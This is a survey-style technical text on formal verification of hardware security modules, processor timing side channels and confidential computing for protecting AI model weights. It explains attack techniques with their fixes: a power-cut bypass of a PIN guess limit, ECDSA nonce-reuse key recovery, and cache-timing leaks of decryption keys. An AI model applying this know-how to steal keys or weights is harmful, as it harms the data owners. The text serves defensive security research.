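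*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) uses the term "hardware security module" (HSM) broadly, to include the security chip in an iPhone, USB security keys, and the devices Apple, Google and WhatsApp use to limit guesses at the PINs that protect cloud backups. By this definition, billions of HSMs are in use. Athalye considers them a good test for formal verification because a flaw in one is serious enough to justify the work, and the whole computer is simple enough to analyse.

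The analysis has to cover the circuit as well as the program. A programmer may write a PIN check that always performs the same steps, but the compiler may turn it into a branch that takes longer for some PINs. On some processors, such as the ARM Cortex-M3, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. A proof about the source code misses both leaks, because source code does not specify how many clock cycles anything takes.

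### Information-preserving refinement

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) proposed a definition of security under which a simulator, using only the operations in the specification, must be able to reproduce whatever an attacker can learn by driving the device's wires, cycle by cycle. The paper proposed this definition because non-interference, the requirement that secrets not affect what an observer can see, does not suit an HSM. A signature depends on the signing key, and it leaves on the same wire as everything else.

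The definition involves two programs, a driver and an emulator. The driver translates each specified operation into signals on the wires, as an honest host would. The emulator, which is the simulator, receives arbitrary signals and must produce the same outputs as the real device. It can call the specified operations but cannot access the secrets behind them.

Let M be the device, S the specification, D the driver and E the emulator. The definition compares two worlds:

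- In the real world, a user's operations go through D to M, and an attacker's signals go straight to M.
- In the ideal world, a user's operations go straight to S, and an attacker's signals go to E, which can call S.

M is an information-preserving refinement of S with respect to D if there is an E for which every sequence of operations and signals produces the same responses in both worlds. The sequence can switch between operations and raw signals at any point, which represents an attacker taking over the host and the owner later moving the device to a clean host.

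To see why this gives security, suppose an attacker could extract a key by sending malformed commands to the real device. The emulator would respond to those commands in the same way, so the attack would work there too. But the emulator can use only the specified operations, so the attacker could have obtained the key by calling those operations. If the specification protects the key, no such attack exists.

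The emulator must also be efficient. Without this condition, a device that leaks an RSA signing key could satisfy the definition, because an emulator with unlimited time could compute that key from the public key. Athalye and colleagues check the condition by reading the emulator's code, not by formal proof.

### One guess at a PIN

Their running example is a device that stores a secret, such as a backup key, behind a PIN. In simplified form, the specification has three variables (the secret, the PIN and a count of wrong guesses) and two operations. The first, store, sets a new secret and PIN and returns the count to zero. The second, retrieve, takes a guess and works as follows:

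1. If the count has reached ten, it returns an error.
2. If the guess is right, it sets the count to zero and returns the secret.
3. If the guess is wrong, it adds one to the count and returns an error.

The physical device has two input wires and two output wires. To make a guess, the driver waits until the device signals that it is ready, then sends the command and the guess bit by bit, holding each bit on the wire for a fixed number of cycles.

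The circuit and its program are public, so the emulator can run a copy of the whole circuit with dummy data in place of the PIN and the secret. After the copy compares the guess with its dummy PIN, the emulator reads the guess from the copy's memory and calls `retrieve` in the specification. It then replaces the copy's result with the real one and, if the guess was right, inserts the real secret. For the proof to succeed, the copy's output must match the real device's in every cycle.

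Suppose the device compares digits one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. If the PIN is 1337, a guess of 1234 takes longer to reject than a guess of 0000, because its first digit is right. The specification returns the same error for both guesses, so no emulator can reproduce the device's timing, and the proof fails.

A delay is acceptable if it reveals only what the specification already reveals. Another verified device generates one-time login codes, and the time it takes to compare the current timestamp with the last one varies. Its specification has an audit operation that returns the last timestamp, so the emulator can look up that timestamp and reproduce the delay.

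The proof attempt for the PIN device exposed a less obvious flaw. The compiler had turned the PIN check into a branch, and the processor took longer on the path for a wrong guess, so the device recorded a wrong guess a few cycles later than it would have reset the count for a right one. If an attacker cut the power between those two moments, a wrong guess would go unrecorded, while a right guess would still reset the count.

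The attacker can get around the limit by making nine ordinary guesses, then trying every possible PIN and cutting the power in the gap each time. One of those PINs is right and resets the count, although the attacker does not learn which. They can then make nine more ordinary guesses. For a four-digit PIN, about 1,100 rounds would cover all 10,000 possibilities.

An ordinary correctness proof would miss this flaw because the device gives the right answer whenever it has power. A crash-safety proof would also miss it, because crash safety requires that an interrupted operation either finish completely or leave no trace. The device meets this requirement, since a right guess finishes and a wrong one leaves no trace.

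Information-preserving refinement excludes the flaw because the emulator would have to decide whether to call retrieve before the power cut, without knowing whether the guess is right. Neither choice matches the device in both cases:

| Guess | Device's count after the power cut | Specification's count if the emulator called retrieve | Specification's count if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Zero | Zero | Unchanged |
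| Wrong | Unchanged | One higher | Unchanged |

Athalye and colleagues fixed the flaw by rewriting the code so that the count changes in the same cycle for right and wrong guesses.

### The devices verified with Knox

Athalye and colleagues carried out these proofs with Knox, a software framework that executes the circuit with symbols in place of unknown values, so that one run covers every possible secret and input. Knox explores symbolic states one cycle at a time and ends a branch when an earlier state already covers it. Once no branches remain, the explored states serve as the proof's invariant. Writing that invariant by hand, as an ordinary induction requires, would be impractical because it would have to relate all the processor's registers in every cycle of the program. The developer guides the search with hints, such as where to split a case in two. Knox checks every hint, so a bad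 one can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

The team verified three devices: the PIN-protected backup, a device that hashes passwords with a stored secret, and the one-time code generator. All three run C and assembly code on PicoRV32, a small open-source processor. The table gives sizes in lines of code. The core specification is the full specification without boilerplate and the definitions of standard algorithms.

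| Device | Core specification | Full specification | Driver | Software | Circuit | Proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN backup | 32 | 60 | 110 | 190 | 2,670 | 470 | 217 minutes |
| Password hasher | 5 | 150 | 90 | 240 | 3,020 | 650 | 78 minutes |
| One-time codes | 10 | 180 | 80 | 360 | 2,950 | 830 | 52 minutes |

These times are for a desktop processor from 2014. Crash safety is a separate property, and proving it as well took up to 16 hours. Athalye and colleagues do not report how many hours of human work the proofs required.

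Verification found bugs at several levels of these small systems:

- Just after a reset, the password hasher's hashing circuit could receive a stray command, because it responded to an address line that did not yet have a defined value. Tests would rarely trigger this.
- The hasher's response time revealed whether it had performed an odd or even number of operations.
- In the code generator, the compiler had reordered two writes to permanent memory, so a power cut at the wrong moment could leave the device relying on incomplete data.
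- The code generator also computed a remainder with an instruction whose duration depended on a hidden intermediate value.

The changes made to fix such leaks and make the proof easier slowed the code generator by 14 percent, to 0.83 milliseconds per code, but did not enlarge the circuit.

Knox could not handle public-key signing, one of the most common tasks of a commercial HSM. The specification describes a signature in abstract mathematics, while the device computes it with heavily optimised arithmetic on 32-bit words. An automatic solver could not prove in one step that the two match.

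### How Parfait divides the proof

One way to narrow the gap is to separate the parts of an HSM that handle secrets from those that do not. *The K2 Architecture for Trustworthy Hardware Security Modules*, by Athalye, Kaashoek and colleagues, describes a design that strictly separates communication, storage and computation on secrets, so that engineers can verify software and hardware independently. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, a 2024 paper by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, presents Parfait, which uses a similar structure. Its devices run a fixed loop that reads a command, loads the stored state, computes the result, saves the new state and sends the response. Only the computation step works with secret values. The other steps move secrets as fixed-size blocks, so it is comparatively easy to make their timing independent of the contents.

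Parfait also divides the proof into five levels:

| Level | What it describes | Link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The device's operations, in the proof language F* | |
| Low* program | Working code that handles bytes, in a C-like part of F* | Proof by the application's developer |
| C program | The same code in C | KaRaMeL compiler |
| Assembly program | Instructions for the processor | CompCert compiler |
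| Circuit | Every register and wire in each cycle, with the program in ROM | Proof by the hardware's developer |

Information-preserving refinement is transitive, so if the circuit refines the assembly program and the assembly program refines the specification, then the circuit refines the specification. Chaining the two emulators shows this. The lower one reproduces the circuit's signals by calling the assembly program's operations, and the upper one reproduces those operations by calling the specification.

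At the second level, the developer proves that each valid command has exactly the specified effect. An invalid command must leave the state unchanged and produce a fixed response. Time appears only at the last level, where each operation becomes a long series of clock cycles. The hardware proof covers the compiled program, so it also catches timing leaks introduced by the compiler.

This proof compares the assembly program with the circuit. Computing a single signature takes tens of millions of cycles, and by the end the symbolic expressions on the two sides would be too complicated for a solver to compare. Parfait's hardware tool, Knox2, therefore compares them at intermediate points, such as branches. If a register holds the same value on both sides, the tool replaces both expressions with one new symbol and continues. This divides the comparison into hundreds of millions of queries that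 are simple enough for the solver.

### The signer and the password hasher

Athalye and colleagues used Parfait to verify a device that signs certificates with ECDSA, a widely used public-key signature scheme, and a new password hasher. They reused code and proofs from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. Each device can run on either of two processors, PicoRV32 or OpenTitan's Ibex core.

| Device | Specification | Software | Circuit with Ibex | Circuit with PicoRV32 | Time to check with Ibex | Time to check with PicoRV32 |
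|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signer | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 13,500 lines | 3,000 lines | 80 hours | 100 hours |
| Password hasher | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 13,500 lines | 3,000 lines | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

The smaller processor takes longer to check because it needs more cycles to run the same program, so the length of the computation matters more here than the size of the circuit. Knox2 checks about 300 cycles of the Ibex signer per second, while the real device runs 100 million per second.

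The proof for the signer's software is about 500 lines long, and the hardware proof about 310. With the framework in place, writing and verifying the password hasher took two hours. Moving to PicoRV32 took another two hours and ten new lines of proof. Both times are for small additions made by the people who built the tools. The team developed the first application and hardware platform together with the framework, so it could not measure the effort for each separately.

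The Ibex proofs by Ploix and colleagues and by lowRISC cover the results of almost any program but not its timing. Parfait covers both, but only for the program in the device's ROM, so every new combination of program and processor needs another run of the checker. The Parfait team also modified Ibex, removing a kind of reset that their tools do not support and replacing the multiplier, which combined several smaller multiplications, with a single full-width one. Ploix and colleagues had excluded the results of multiplication, so neither their proof nor Parfait's fully covers Ibex's original multiplier.

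The verified signer produces only 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 for the commercial Nitrokey HSM 2 and 13.7 for the YubiHSM 2, although these devices use different processors and clock speeds. Most of the difference comes from the CompCert compiler, which has a correctness proof but generates slower code than ordinary compilers. With GCC, which is unverified, the same device reached 8.1 signatures per second. Athalye suggests that a certificate authority could run several verified signers in parallel.

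### What the proofs exclude

This suggestion illustrates how a verified device can still be unsafe. Each ECDSA signature needs a number k, called a nonce, that nobody else can predict and that the signer never uses twice. The verified device computes its nonces from a second secret key and a counter. If two devices held the same signing key, the same second key and the same counter value, they could sign different messages with the same nonce. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hashes of the messages, and s₁ and s₂ the second halves of the signatures. In the modular arithmetic that ECDSA uses,

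s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / k.

Anyone with both messages and signatures can solve for k and then compute the signing key. Both devices would still meet their specification, and the proof would remain valid. Athalye therefore says parallel devices should share a signing key but have different second keys.

The proofs assume an attacker who controls the host remotely and can send any digital signal. They do not cover leaks through power use, electromagnetic radiation or temperature, or an attacker who applies voltages outside the permitted range. They also exclude physical attacks, such as inducing errors with a laser or opening the chip to read its memory. They do cover a simple loss of power, because their model includes resets.

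The main danger for a certificate authority is remote control of the host, but a state that makes an operation a top priority may also get into the building. The device would then need defences such as the masking in OpenTitan, which splits secrets into random shares. Masking uses fresh random bits, but Parfait requires a deterministic description of the circuit. Zhao (2024) extended the definition to HSMs with true random number generators, which the original excludes.

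Engineers also have to trust the specification, the driver and the proof tools. Parfait uses three different tools, and the arguments that connect their results are on paper. The correctness proof for KaRaMeL, the compiler from Low* to C, is also on paper and is only partial.

### An HSM for model weights

An HSM for weights would have to decrypt the weights, run the model and release only a limited amount of output. The specification could be short, with a state that includes the weights W and a remaining output budget b. For each prompt, the device would compute an answer from W, subtract the answer's length from b and return the answer, or return an error if the budget were too small.

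If a real device were an information-preserving refinement of this specification, nobody could learn more about the weights from its timing or by sending it malformed commands than the answers already reveal. The specification must still include the budget, because an attacker could hide pieces of the weights in the answers, as in the three-realm facility.

The verified signer is a very different machine from the one that would have to meet this specification:

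| | Verified ECDSA signer | HSM for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state | 56 bytes | About 1 TB |
| Input | A 32-byte message, or new keys | Prompts of varying length |
| Output | A 64-byte signature | Answers of varying length |
| Workload | One command at a time | Many users at once |
| Hardware | One small processor | One or more accelerators |

The present method is far too slow for such a device. Reading 1 TB of weights once, at four bytes per cycle, takes 250 billion cycles. At 304 cycles per second, its rate for the Ibex signer, Knox2 would need roughly 26 years to step through them. An accelerator reads far more per cycle, but each cycle would also take longer to simulate. A practical proof would have to exploit the repetition in the accelerator's calculations instead of stepping through every cycle.

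Knox can verify small hashing circuits beside the processor, but Parfait does not support hardware accelerators. Athalye also lists support for parallel operations, fast connections such as PCIe and out-of-order processors as future work. The specification must also be deterministic, but the rounding errors in a model's arithmetic depend on the order of the additions, which can vary on a parallel chip. Designers would have to fix that order or specify which differences they allow.

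Releasing the decryption key is a much smaller task. A separate HSM could do the job of the key server described earlier, which releases the key only to accelerators that attest to approved firmware. The HSM would also check that the request is fresh and encrypt the key so that only that accelerator can read it. This takes signatures, hashing, encryption and a few comparisons, so the device would be similar in size and kind to the verified signer. Proving the HSM correct would not protect the key after release, and the HSM could not detect an attestation forged with an accelerator's stolen identity key.

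Verifying an output limiter is also feasible. Its core is a counter that the device checks before it acts, much like the count of wrong guesses in the PIN device. It could also have the same kind of flaw. If the limiter sent data before recording it in permanent memory, an attacker could cut the power after each transmission and never use up the budget. Parfait's fixed loop avoids this by saving the new state before it sends the response.

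A budget that refills by the day or month is harder because it needs a clock, and Athalye lists real-time clocks for rate limits among features the definition does not yet cover. One alternative is a budget that increases only when the device receives a signed approval from the people in charge. Another is to count the device's own clock cycles, as in the rate limiter described earlier, and protect the clock from tampering.

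The limiter should be fast enough. Athalye and colleagues tested the one-time-code device with a serial connection of 2 million bits per second, which carries up to 200 kB of data per second. RAND's cap of 50 GB per month at SL5 averages about 19 kB per second. A connection like the one they tested could therefore carry all the output that RAND would allow, while the model ran on unverified accelerators behind the limiter.

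## Processors that leak secrets through timing

Each verified HSM runs one fixed program, and its proof covers the timing of that program on that processor. A server's processor runs many programs, some possibly hostile, and nobody can verify every one together with the hardware. Security then depends on what the processor reveals about any program it runs. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks disclosed in 2018, showed that a processor can carry out every instruction correctly and still reveal protected data.

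### What the instruction set left out

An instruction set specifies what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, notes that a read can take a few cycles if the data are in a cache and hundreds if they are in main memory. How long a read takes can therefore reveal what data the processor used recently.

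Caches leak more when a processor also works ahead. At a branch, where a program continues in one of two ways, the processor would often have to wait for the data that decide between them. To save time, it predicts the outcome and continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the registers and memory. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) calls the work on the wrong path transient execution, because it should disappear without side effects. But the processor does not fully restore its caches. If the discarded instructions used a secret, the contents of the caches may depend on that secret, and so may the timing of later instructions.

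Spectre exploits wrong predictions of this kind. Meltdown exploits a forbidden read, which the processor blocks only after later instructions have briefly used the data. In both attacks, the registers and memory still end up with the contents the instruction set specifies. A proof that they always match the specification would therefore succeed on a processor with either flaw.

Blocking one leak at a time did not solve the problem. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* how Intel responded to a later attack by clearing a cache whenever the processor switched between programs. Further attacks then used small buffers beside that cache. Designers had no general statement of what a processor may reveal, so they had nothing to check a repair against.

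### Why a slow leak is enough

A slow leak is a poor way to steal model weights directly because they are so large. At a hypothetical 1 kB per second, a 1 TB model would take about 32 years to leak. But organisations encrypt stored weights, and RAND notes that a side channel can instead reveal the decryption key. A 32-byte key would leak in 0.03 seconds at the same rate. At one bit per minute, the weights would take about 15 million years to leak, but the key would still take less than four and a half hours.

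The thief also needs a copy of the encrypted file, but could get it from a backup or a drive in transit, which defenders may guard less closely because the data is encrypted. A limiter on the outgoing cable does not prevent leaks between programs on the same machine.

How much an attacker can observe depends on where they are. Reineke distinguishes attackers who measure a program's total running time, sometimes remotely, from those who share its hardware and time their own memory accesses, as can happen in a cloud. A third group can follow the program's activity continuously. An attacker could share hardware in an isolated AI facility if hostile code in a confined environment ran on a processor that also handled keys.

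### A contract for leaks

In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) proposed adding a hardware-software contract to the instruction set that specifies what a program's execution may reveal. Programmers keep secrets out of that information, and chip designers ensure that the processor reveals nothing more.

Let p be a program, and let σ and σ′ be two possible starting contents of the registers and memory. C(p, σ) is the list of everything the contract allows the run to reveal, and H(p, σ) is what the attacker observes of the hardware during the run. Both runs start with the same contents in the caches and predictors. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all p, σ and σ′,

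if C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′), then H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′).

In other words, two runs that look alike under the contract must also look alike to the attacker. The basic contract reveals which instructions run and the address of every read and write in memory. Consider this program with one branch:

1. If a is 0, go to line 3.
2. Read the memory at the address in register r.
3. Stop.

Suppose a is 0 in both runs, and the secret r is 100 in one and 200 in the other. The correct path skips line 2.

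| | r = 100 | r = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic contract reveals | Lines 1, 3 | Lines 1, 3 |
| Cache after the run, no speculation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cache after the run, wrong prediction | Holds data from address 100 | Holds data from address 200 |
| Speculative contract reveals | Line 1, discarded read at 100, line 3 | Line 1, discarded read at 200, line 3 |

The two runs look alike under the basic contract. A processor that does not speculate treats them alike, so it passes this test. But a processor that mispredicts the branch starts the read on line 2 and leaves a trace of r in its cache, which violates the contract.

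The speculative contract in the last row also reveals the addresses that the processor might use after a wrong prediction. Under this contract the runs look different, so the condition no longer requires the hardware to hide r. The programmer has to protect r instead, for example with an instruction that stops speculation at the branch. If a is secret, even the basic contract reveals whether a is 0, because the program visits line 2 only when a is not 0.

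The speculative contract assumes that every branch prediction is wrong and follows the wrong path for a limited number of steps before returning to the right one, so it does not need to describe how a processor predicts branches. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) formally proves that this simplification is valid for a toy instruction set with three instructions. It also proves that a contract can list instructions in program order even if the hardware runs them in a different order.

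The usefulness of a proof depends on its contract. If a contract reveals the entire contents of registers and memory, even a very leaky processor satisfies it, because two runs have the same contract trace only if they start from the same contents. With a stricter contract, if a program's contract trace is the same for every key and the processor satisfies the contract, then the attacker's observations are also the same for every key. The program therefore satisfies non-interference, and the programmer doesn't have to study the processor's internal design.

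Guarnieri and colleagues considered constant-time programming, in which trusted code such as an encryption routine keeps secrets out of its branches and memory addresses, and sandboxing, in which the system confines an untrusted program to its own region of memory. The hardware defences against Spectre that they analysed supported sandboxing, but constant-time programs still needed extra checks. The example suggests a reason, since r was in a register before the branch and a defence that protects only data read during speculation would not protect it.

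These results concern simplified models of processors. Such models can omit the small buffers that later attacks used, so other researchers developed methods that check the RTL itself.

### Unique Program Execution Checking

*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh et al., 2018) introduced Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC). UPEC leaves the software unspecified, so the solver either finds a program that exposes a leak or proves that none exists. It takes two copies of the RTL that differ only in the confidential data and checks whether that difference can influence the attacker's program.

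*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that the solver starts its search from a symbolic state that stands for every possible history of inputs, rather than from reset. A proof over a few cycles can then cover a processor that has run for years. As in other proofs by induction, engineers have to write invariants to exclude starting states that the processor can never reach.

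Researchers used UPEC in a proof for BOOM, an open-source processor core that runs instructions out of order, starting each one when its data are ready. Tan and colleagues call the proof a breakthrough but say it was possible because the version of BOOM verified delayed every speculative read until the processor had settled all earlier branches. With this defence, confidential data never spread into the rest of the core, and the inductive step needed only one cycle. Many other defences let such data move through the core and block only certain uses of them, so the same invariant fails.

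The BOOM proof also considered only wrong branch predictions, but a processor can discard work for other reasons, such as a faulty memory access. UPEC also requires considerable expertise, and it sometimes takes more than 20,000 lines of code, according to MIT CSAIL's *Giving verification more logic and more scale*.

*A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) presents a later variant that checks only whether an instruction's duration depends on the data it processes. A successful inductive proof shows that the timing of a set of instructions does not depend on that data. Software that uses only these instructions to handle secrets avoids this kind of leak.

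### LeaVe

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presented LeaVe, the first tool to check RTL directly against a contract. LeaVe also compares two copies of the processor, but it finds most of the invariant automatically. It starts with the candidate invariant that every register and wire has the same value in both copies. When the solver finds a counterexample, LeaVe drops the equalities that fail and tries again. The remaining equalities form an inductive invariant. If they imply that instructions finish at the same time in both copies, the proof is complete.

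Wang and colleagues made proving the contract practical by proving security separately from correctness. A direct proof needs two copies of the processor and two of a reference model that executes the instruction set. If engineers have already proved that the processor follows its instruction set, LeaVe can read the contract's information from the processor and leave out the reference models. This cut the proof time for Sodor, a small teaching processor, from 33.5 hours to 98 minutes.

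The table gives the strictest contract that LeaVe could prove for five designs.

| Core | What the contract reveals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, three stages | Instructions and their addresses | 11 minutes |
| Sodor, two stages | The same, and branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default version | The same as Sodor, whether a divisor is zero, whether memory accesses are aligned | 24.7 hours |
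| Ibex with a one-line cache | The same as Sodor, whether a divisor is zero, memory addresses | 23.3 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | The same as default Ibex, and the numbers multiplied | 21.5 hours |

Each entry shows programmers what to avoid. The default Ibex divides by zero in one cycle and by any other number in 37, so whether a divisor is zero must not depend on a secret. LeaVe found a subtler leak in Sodor, in a branch whose target is the next instruction. The program runs the same instructions whether or not the processor takes the branch, but the timing differs because Sodor always predicts that it will not take it.

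All these cores handle instructions in order, and LeaVe supports only processors that finish at most one instruction per cycle. The attacker in these proofs sees only when instructions finish. Wang and colleagues also assumed that no interrupts or exceptions occur. Since forbidden reads raise exceptions, the proofs do not cover the circumstances in which Meltdown leaks data.

### Contract Shadow Logic

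Contract Shadow Logic, Tan and colleagues' method, extends the two-copy approach to out-of-order cores. The processor's designers add monitoring code, called shadow logic, that records each instruction as it finishes and reconstructs the information the contract allows to leak. The manufactured chip does not contain this code. Writing the shadow logic took three to ten hours per processor.

When the attacker's view first differs between the two copies, some instructions are still in progress, and one of them may reveal information that the contract allows it to reveal. The checker therefore waits for these instructions to finish before it reports a violation. By then one copy may be ahead of the other, so the shadow logic pauses the faster copy's clock until both have finished the same instruction.

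Tan and colleagues tested the method on Sodor and three out-of-order cores. The smallest, SimpleOoO, is their own design of about 1,000 lines with only four kinds of instruction. For a version with a defence against Spectre, the method completed a sandboxing proof in 151 minutes. The four-machine approach had produced no result after seven days. LeaVe eliminated all its candidate invariants in about two hours, so it could not determine whether the design was secure.

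They then compared five defences from the research literature on SimpleOoO. Four satisfied the sandboxing contract, and the proofs took between 21 minutes and 45 hours. Only two satisfied the constant-time contract, and the tool found a leak in each of the other three within six minutes. This agrees with Guarnieri and colleagues' finding that defences that confine untrusted programs may not protect a trusted program's keys.

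For BOOM, the method found leaks but did not produce a proof. In two hours it found a violation of the sandboxing contract that began with a misaligned memory access, which the UPEC proof did not cover. After excluding such accesses, Tan and colleagues found another leak in 8.7 hours. When they excluded that too, the search timed out after a day. The main obstacle is the size of the reorder buffer, which tracks instructions in progress. Proof time grows exponentially with the number of entries, and a realistic buffer usually has more than 100, compared with four in SimpleOoO.

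### The largest verified design

BOOM appears to be the largest core with a published proof about timing leaks. Its small configuration is about 136,000 lines of Verilog, but the proofs cover only restricted properties. The UPEC proof is for one conservative defence against one cause of speculation. Reineke describes a newer tool, VeloCT, that identifies which BOOM instructions programs can safely use with secret data. The property VeloCT proves excludes all branches and memory instructions, even on public data, so it does not apply to most real programs.

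For contracts that do allow branches and memory accesses, proofs have been completed only for much smaller designs. Ibex is the most realistic of these, and the proof for SimpleOoO shows that a processor with out-of-order execution can be verified. Reineke concluded in October 2026 that current techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors. *Granite* (2026) proposes a modular method, which could help if it lets engineers verify a large core one component at a time. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) examines BOOM configurations up to the largest, Mega, but it simulates random programs and does not provide proofs.

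LeaVe and Contract Shadow Logic also assume that the processor follows its instruction set, which is hard to prove for an out-of-order design. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) presents the first such proof for a multiprocessor that engineers could turn into a circuit. The multiprocessor's cores omit register renaming, a common technique for running more instructions at once, and cannot handle several instructions per cycle.

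### Proving fast processors or using simple ones

Engineers can either try to prove that complex processors satisfy useful contracts or move secrets to processors simple enough to verify now.

The argument for verifying complex processors is that they already handle secrets when they decrypt files, secure network connections and run the software that manages accelerators. Moving all these tasks elsewhere would mean redesigning the system, and any secret the designers overlooked would remain exposed. A verified processor would protect every program that follows its contract, and would be fast enough for large services.

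The defences that are easiest to prove secure also tend to restrict speculation most. On SimpleOoO, the proof took 21 minutes when the processor delayed every memory access until it was certain to be needed, and 151 minutes when it delayed only those that followed a branch. Most buyers cannot attempt such a proof because commercial designs are secret. Arm and Intel now document instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process, but Reineke points out that these guarantees do not exclude variations caused by speculation. Outsiders can also test finished chips. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but they cannot show that none remain.

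A server that checks attestations and releases decryption keys does little work, so it can use a simple processor without speculative execution. A proof of an Ibex-sized core takes about a day. If that core runs no outside software, an attacker on the host can observe only its messages and response times, which Knox's method already covers. This design requires an extra device and makes cryptography slower.

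A simple core can still leak secrets through timing. Ploix and colleagues checked the results of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small core, against its specification, yet it had a leak similar to Meltdown. *VeriCHERI* (2024) adapted UPEC to processors of this type. *Unique Program Execution Checking*, a list of findings from the German university RPTU, records that a program could test particular bits of data outside its own compartment. A small core therefore needs its own timing proof, and its software must still follow the contract.

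For a facility that needs protection soon, simple processors are the better choice for handling keys. Fast, complex chips still have to process the weights, but a slow leak there is less serious because the file is so large. This division works only if software on the fast chip cannot reach the key, for example because a dedicated decryption circuit holds it, and if any leak from that chip is slow. At 1 MB per second, a 1 TB model would leak in full in under 12 days.

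## Confidential computing on Arm processors and AI accelerators

Even if a simple processor guards the decryption key, a faster chip has to hold the decrypted weights while the model runs. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory that holds them, and so can an attacker who takes control of the operating system. Confidential computing removes this access by running the model in a hardware-isolated environment. RAND asks for it from SL4 upwards. The most fully documented proofs of such a system are for Arm's processors and cover firmware and a written specification. Much less is public about the accelerators that would hold the weights.

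### How the weights reach the isolated environment

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes how to serve a model in this way. Three parties take part: the model's owner, the user, and the provider who runs the servers. The owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two, and the user wants the same for prompts and answers. The provider wants to assure both that it cannot read any of this. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are not yet practical for large models, so the weights must exist in readable form somewhere. The design confines them to the isolated environment:

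1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage.
2. A program on the host starts the isolated environment and passes it the encrypted file.
3. The environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends a key server a signed attestation that contains hashes of its code and the public key.
4. The key server checks the signature and the hashes. If they match the approved program, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
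5. The environment recovers the key, decrypts the weights and begins to answer prompts.

The host carries all these messages and may be hostile. If the environment sent its public key separately from the attestation, the host could forward the genuine attestation with its own public key, and the server would encrypt the weights' key so that the host could decrypt it. Signing the attestation and public key together prevents this.

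The key server also has to reject retired versions of the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise use a known flaw in a retired version to reach the weights. Devices enforce a minimum firmware version for the same reason.

The approved program only loads and runs models and contains no secrets, so all three parties can inspect its code. If its build process always produces the same file from the same code, each party can compile it and check that the others have added nothing. The program also stays the same when the owner replaces the model, which makes it a good candidate for formal verification because engineers would not have to repeat a proof for each set of weights.

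Anthropic names the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for developing confidential inference. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic take three requirements from RAND's 2024 report:

- The isolated environment includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the environment and stays there.
- Auditors have checked and signed the code in advance and confirmed that it does not leak the weights.

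RAND's requirement about the key is awkward to meet. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could edit the service's policy and decrypt the weights. A key server on the owner's machine avoids that risk but needs careful engineering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording effectively requires a key server inside the isolated environment, which is difficult where the environment has no permanent storage. Taken literally, the wording also rules out a separate HSM of the kind Athalye and colleagues verified, although such a device would be easier to prove correct.

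The design covers only inference, so readable copies left over from training need separate protection, as they do with RAND's inference centres.

### How Arm divides the work

The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) isolates virtual machines, which are software versions of a computer that share one physical machine. Arm calls a protected virtual machine a Realm. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. Under CCA, it still allocates memory and processor time to each Realm but cannot read the Realm's data.

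*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains how hardware and firmware together protect Realm memory. The hardware divides memory into 4 KB blocks called granules and keeps a table that assigns each granule to one of four "worlds". Ordinary software, including the hypervisor, runs in the normal world, and Realms run in the Realm world. A small root monitor runs alone in a third world and can access all memory, while the platform's security services run in the fourth. The hardware checks the table on every memory access, including those by attached devices, and blocks normal-world software from Realm memory.

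The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), rather than the table, separates one Realm from another. It is firmware that controls the Realms' page tables, which translate the addresses a Realm uses into physical memory addresses. When the hypervisor tries to give a granule to the Realm world, the RMM checks its records to confirm that the granule is free, calls the root monitor to change the hardware table, and records the new status. The RMM also ensures that unused granules in the Realm world contain only zeros, so old data cannot leak when a granule is reused.

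This division keeps the hardware simple but makes the firmware critical. A mistake in the RMM could expose every Realm on the machine.

### What the 2022 proof establishes

Li and colleagues at Columbia University and Arm verified an early prototype of this firmware in the Coq theorem prover. They proved confidentiality, meaning that only a Realm can observe the changes it makes to its private data, and integrity, meaning that a Realm never observes a change it did not make. They did not try to prove that a Realm keeps running, because the hypervisor may stop it at any time.

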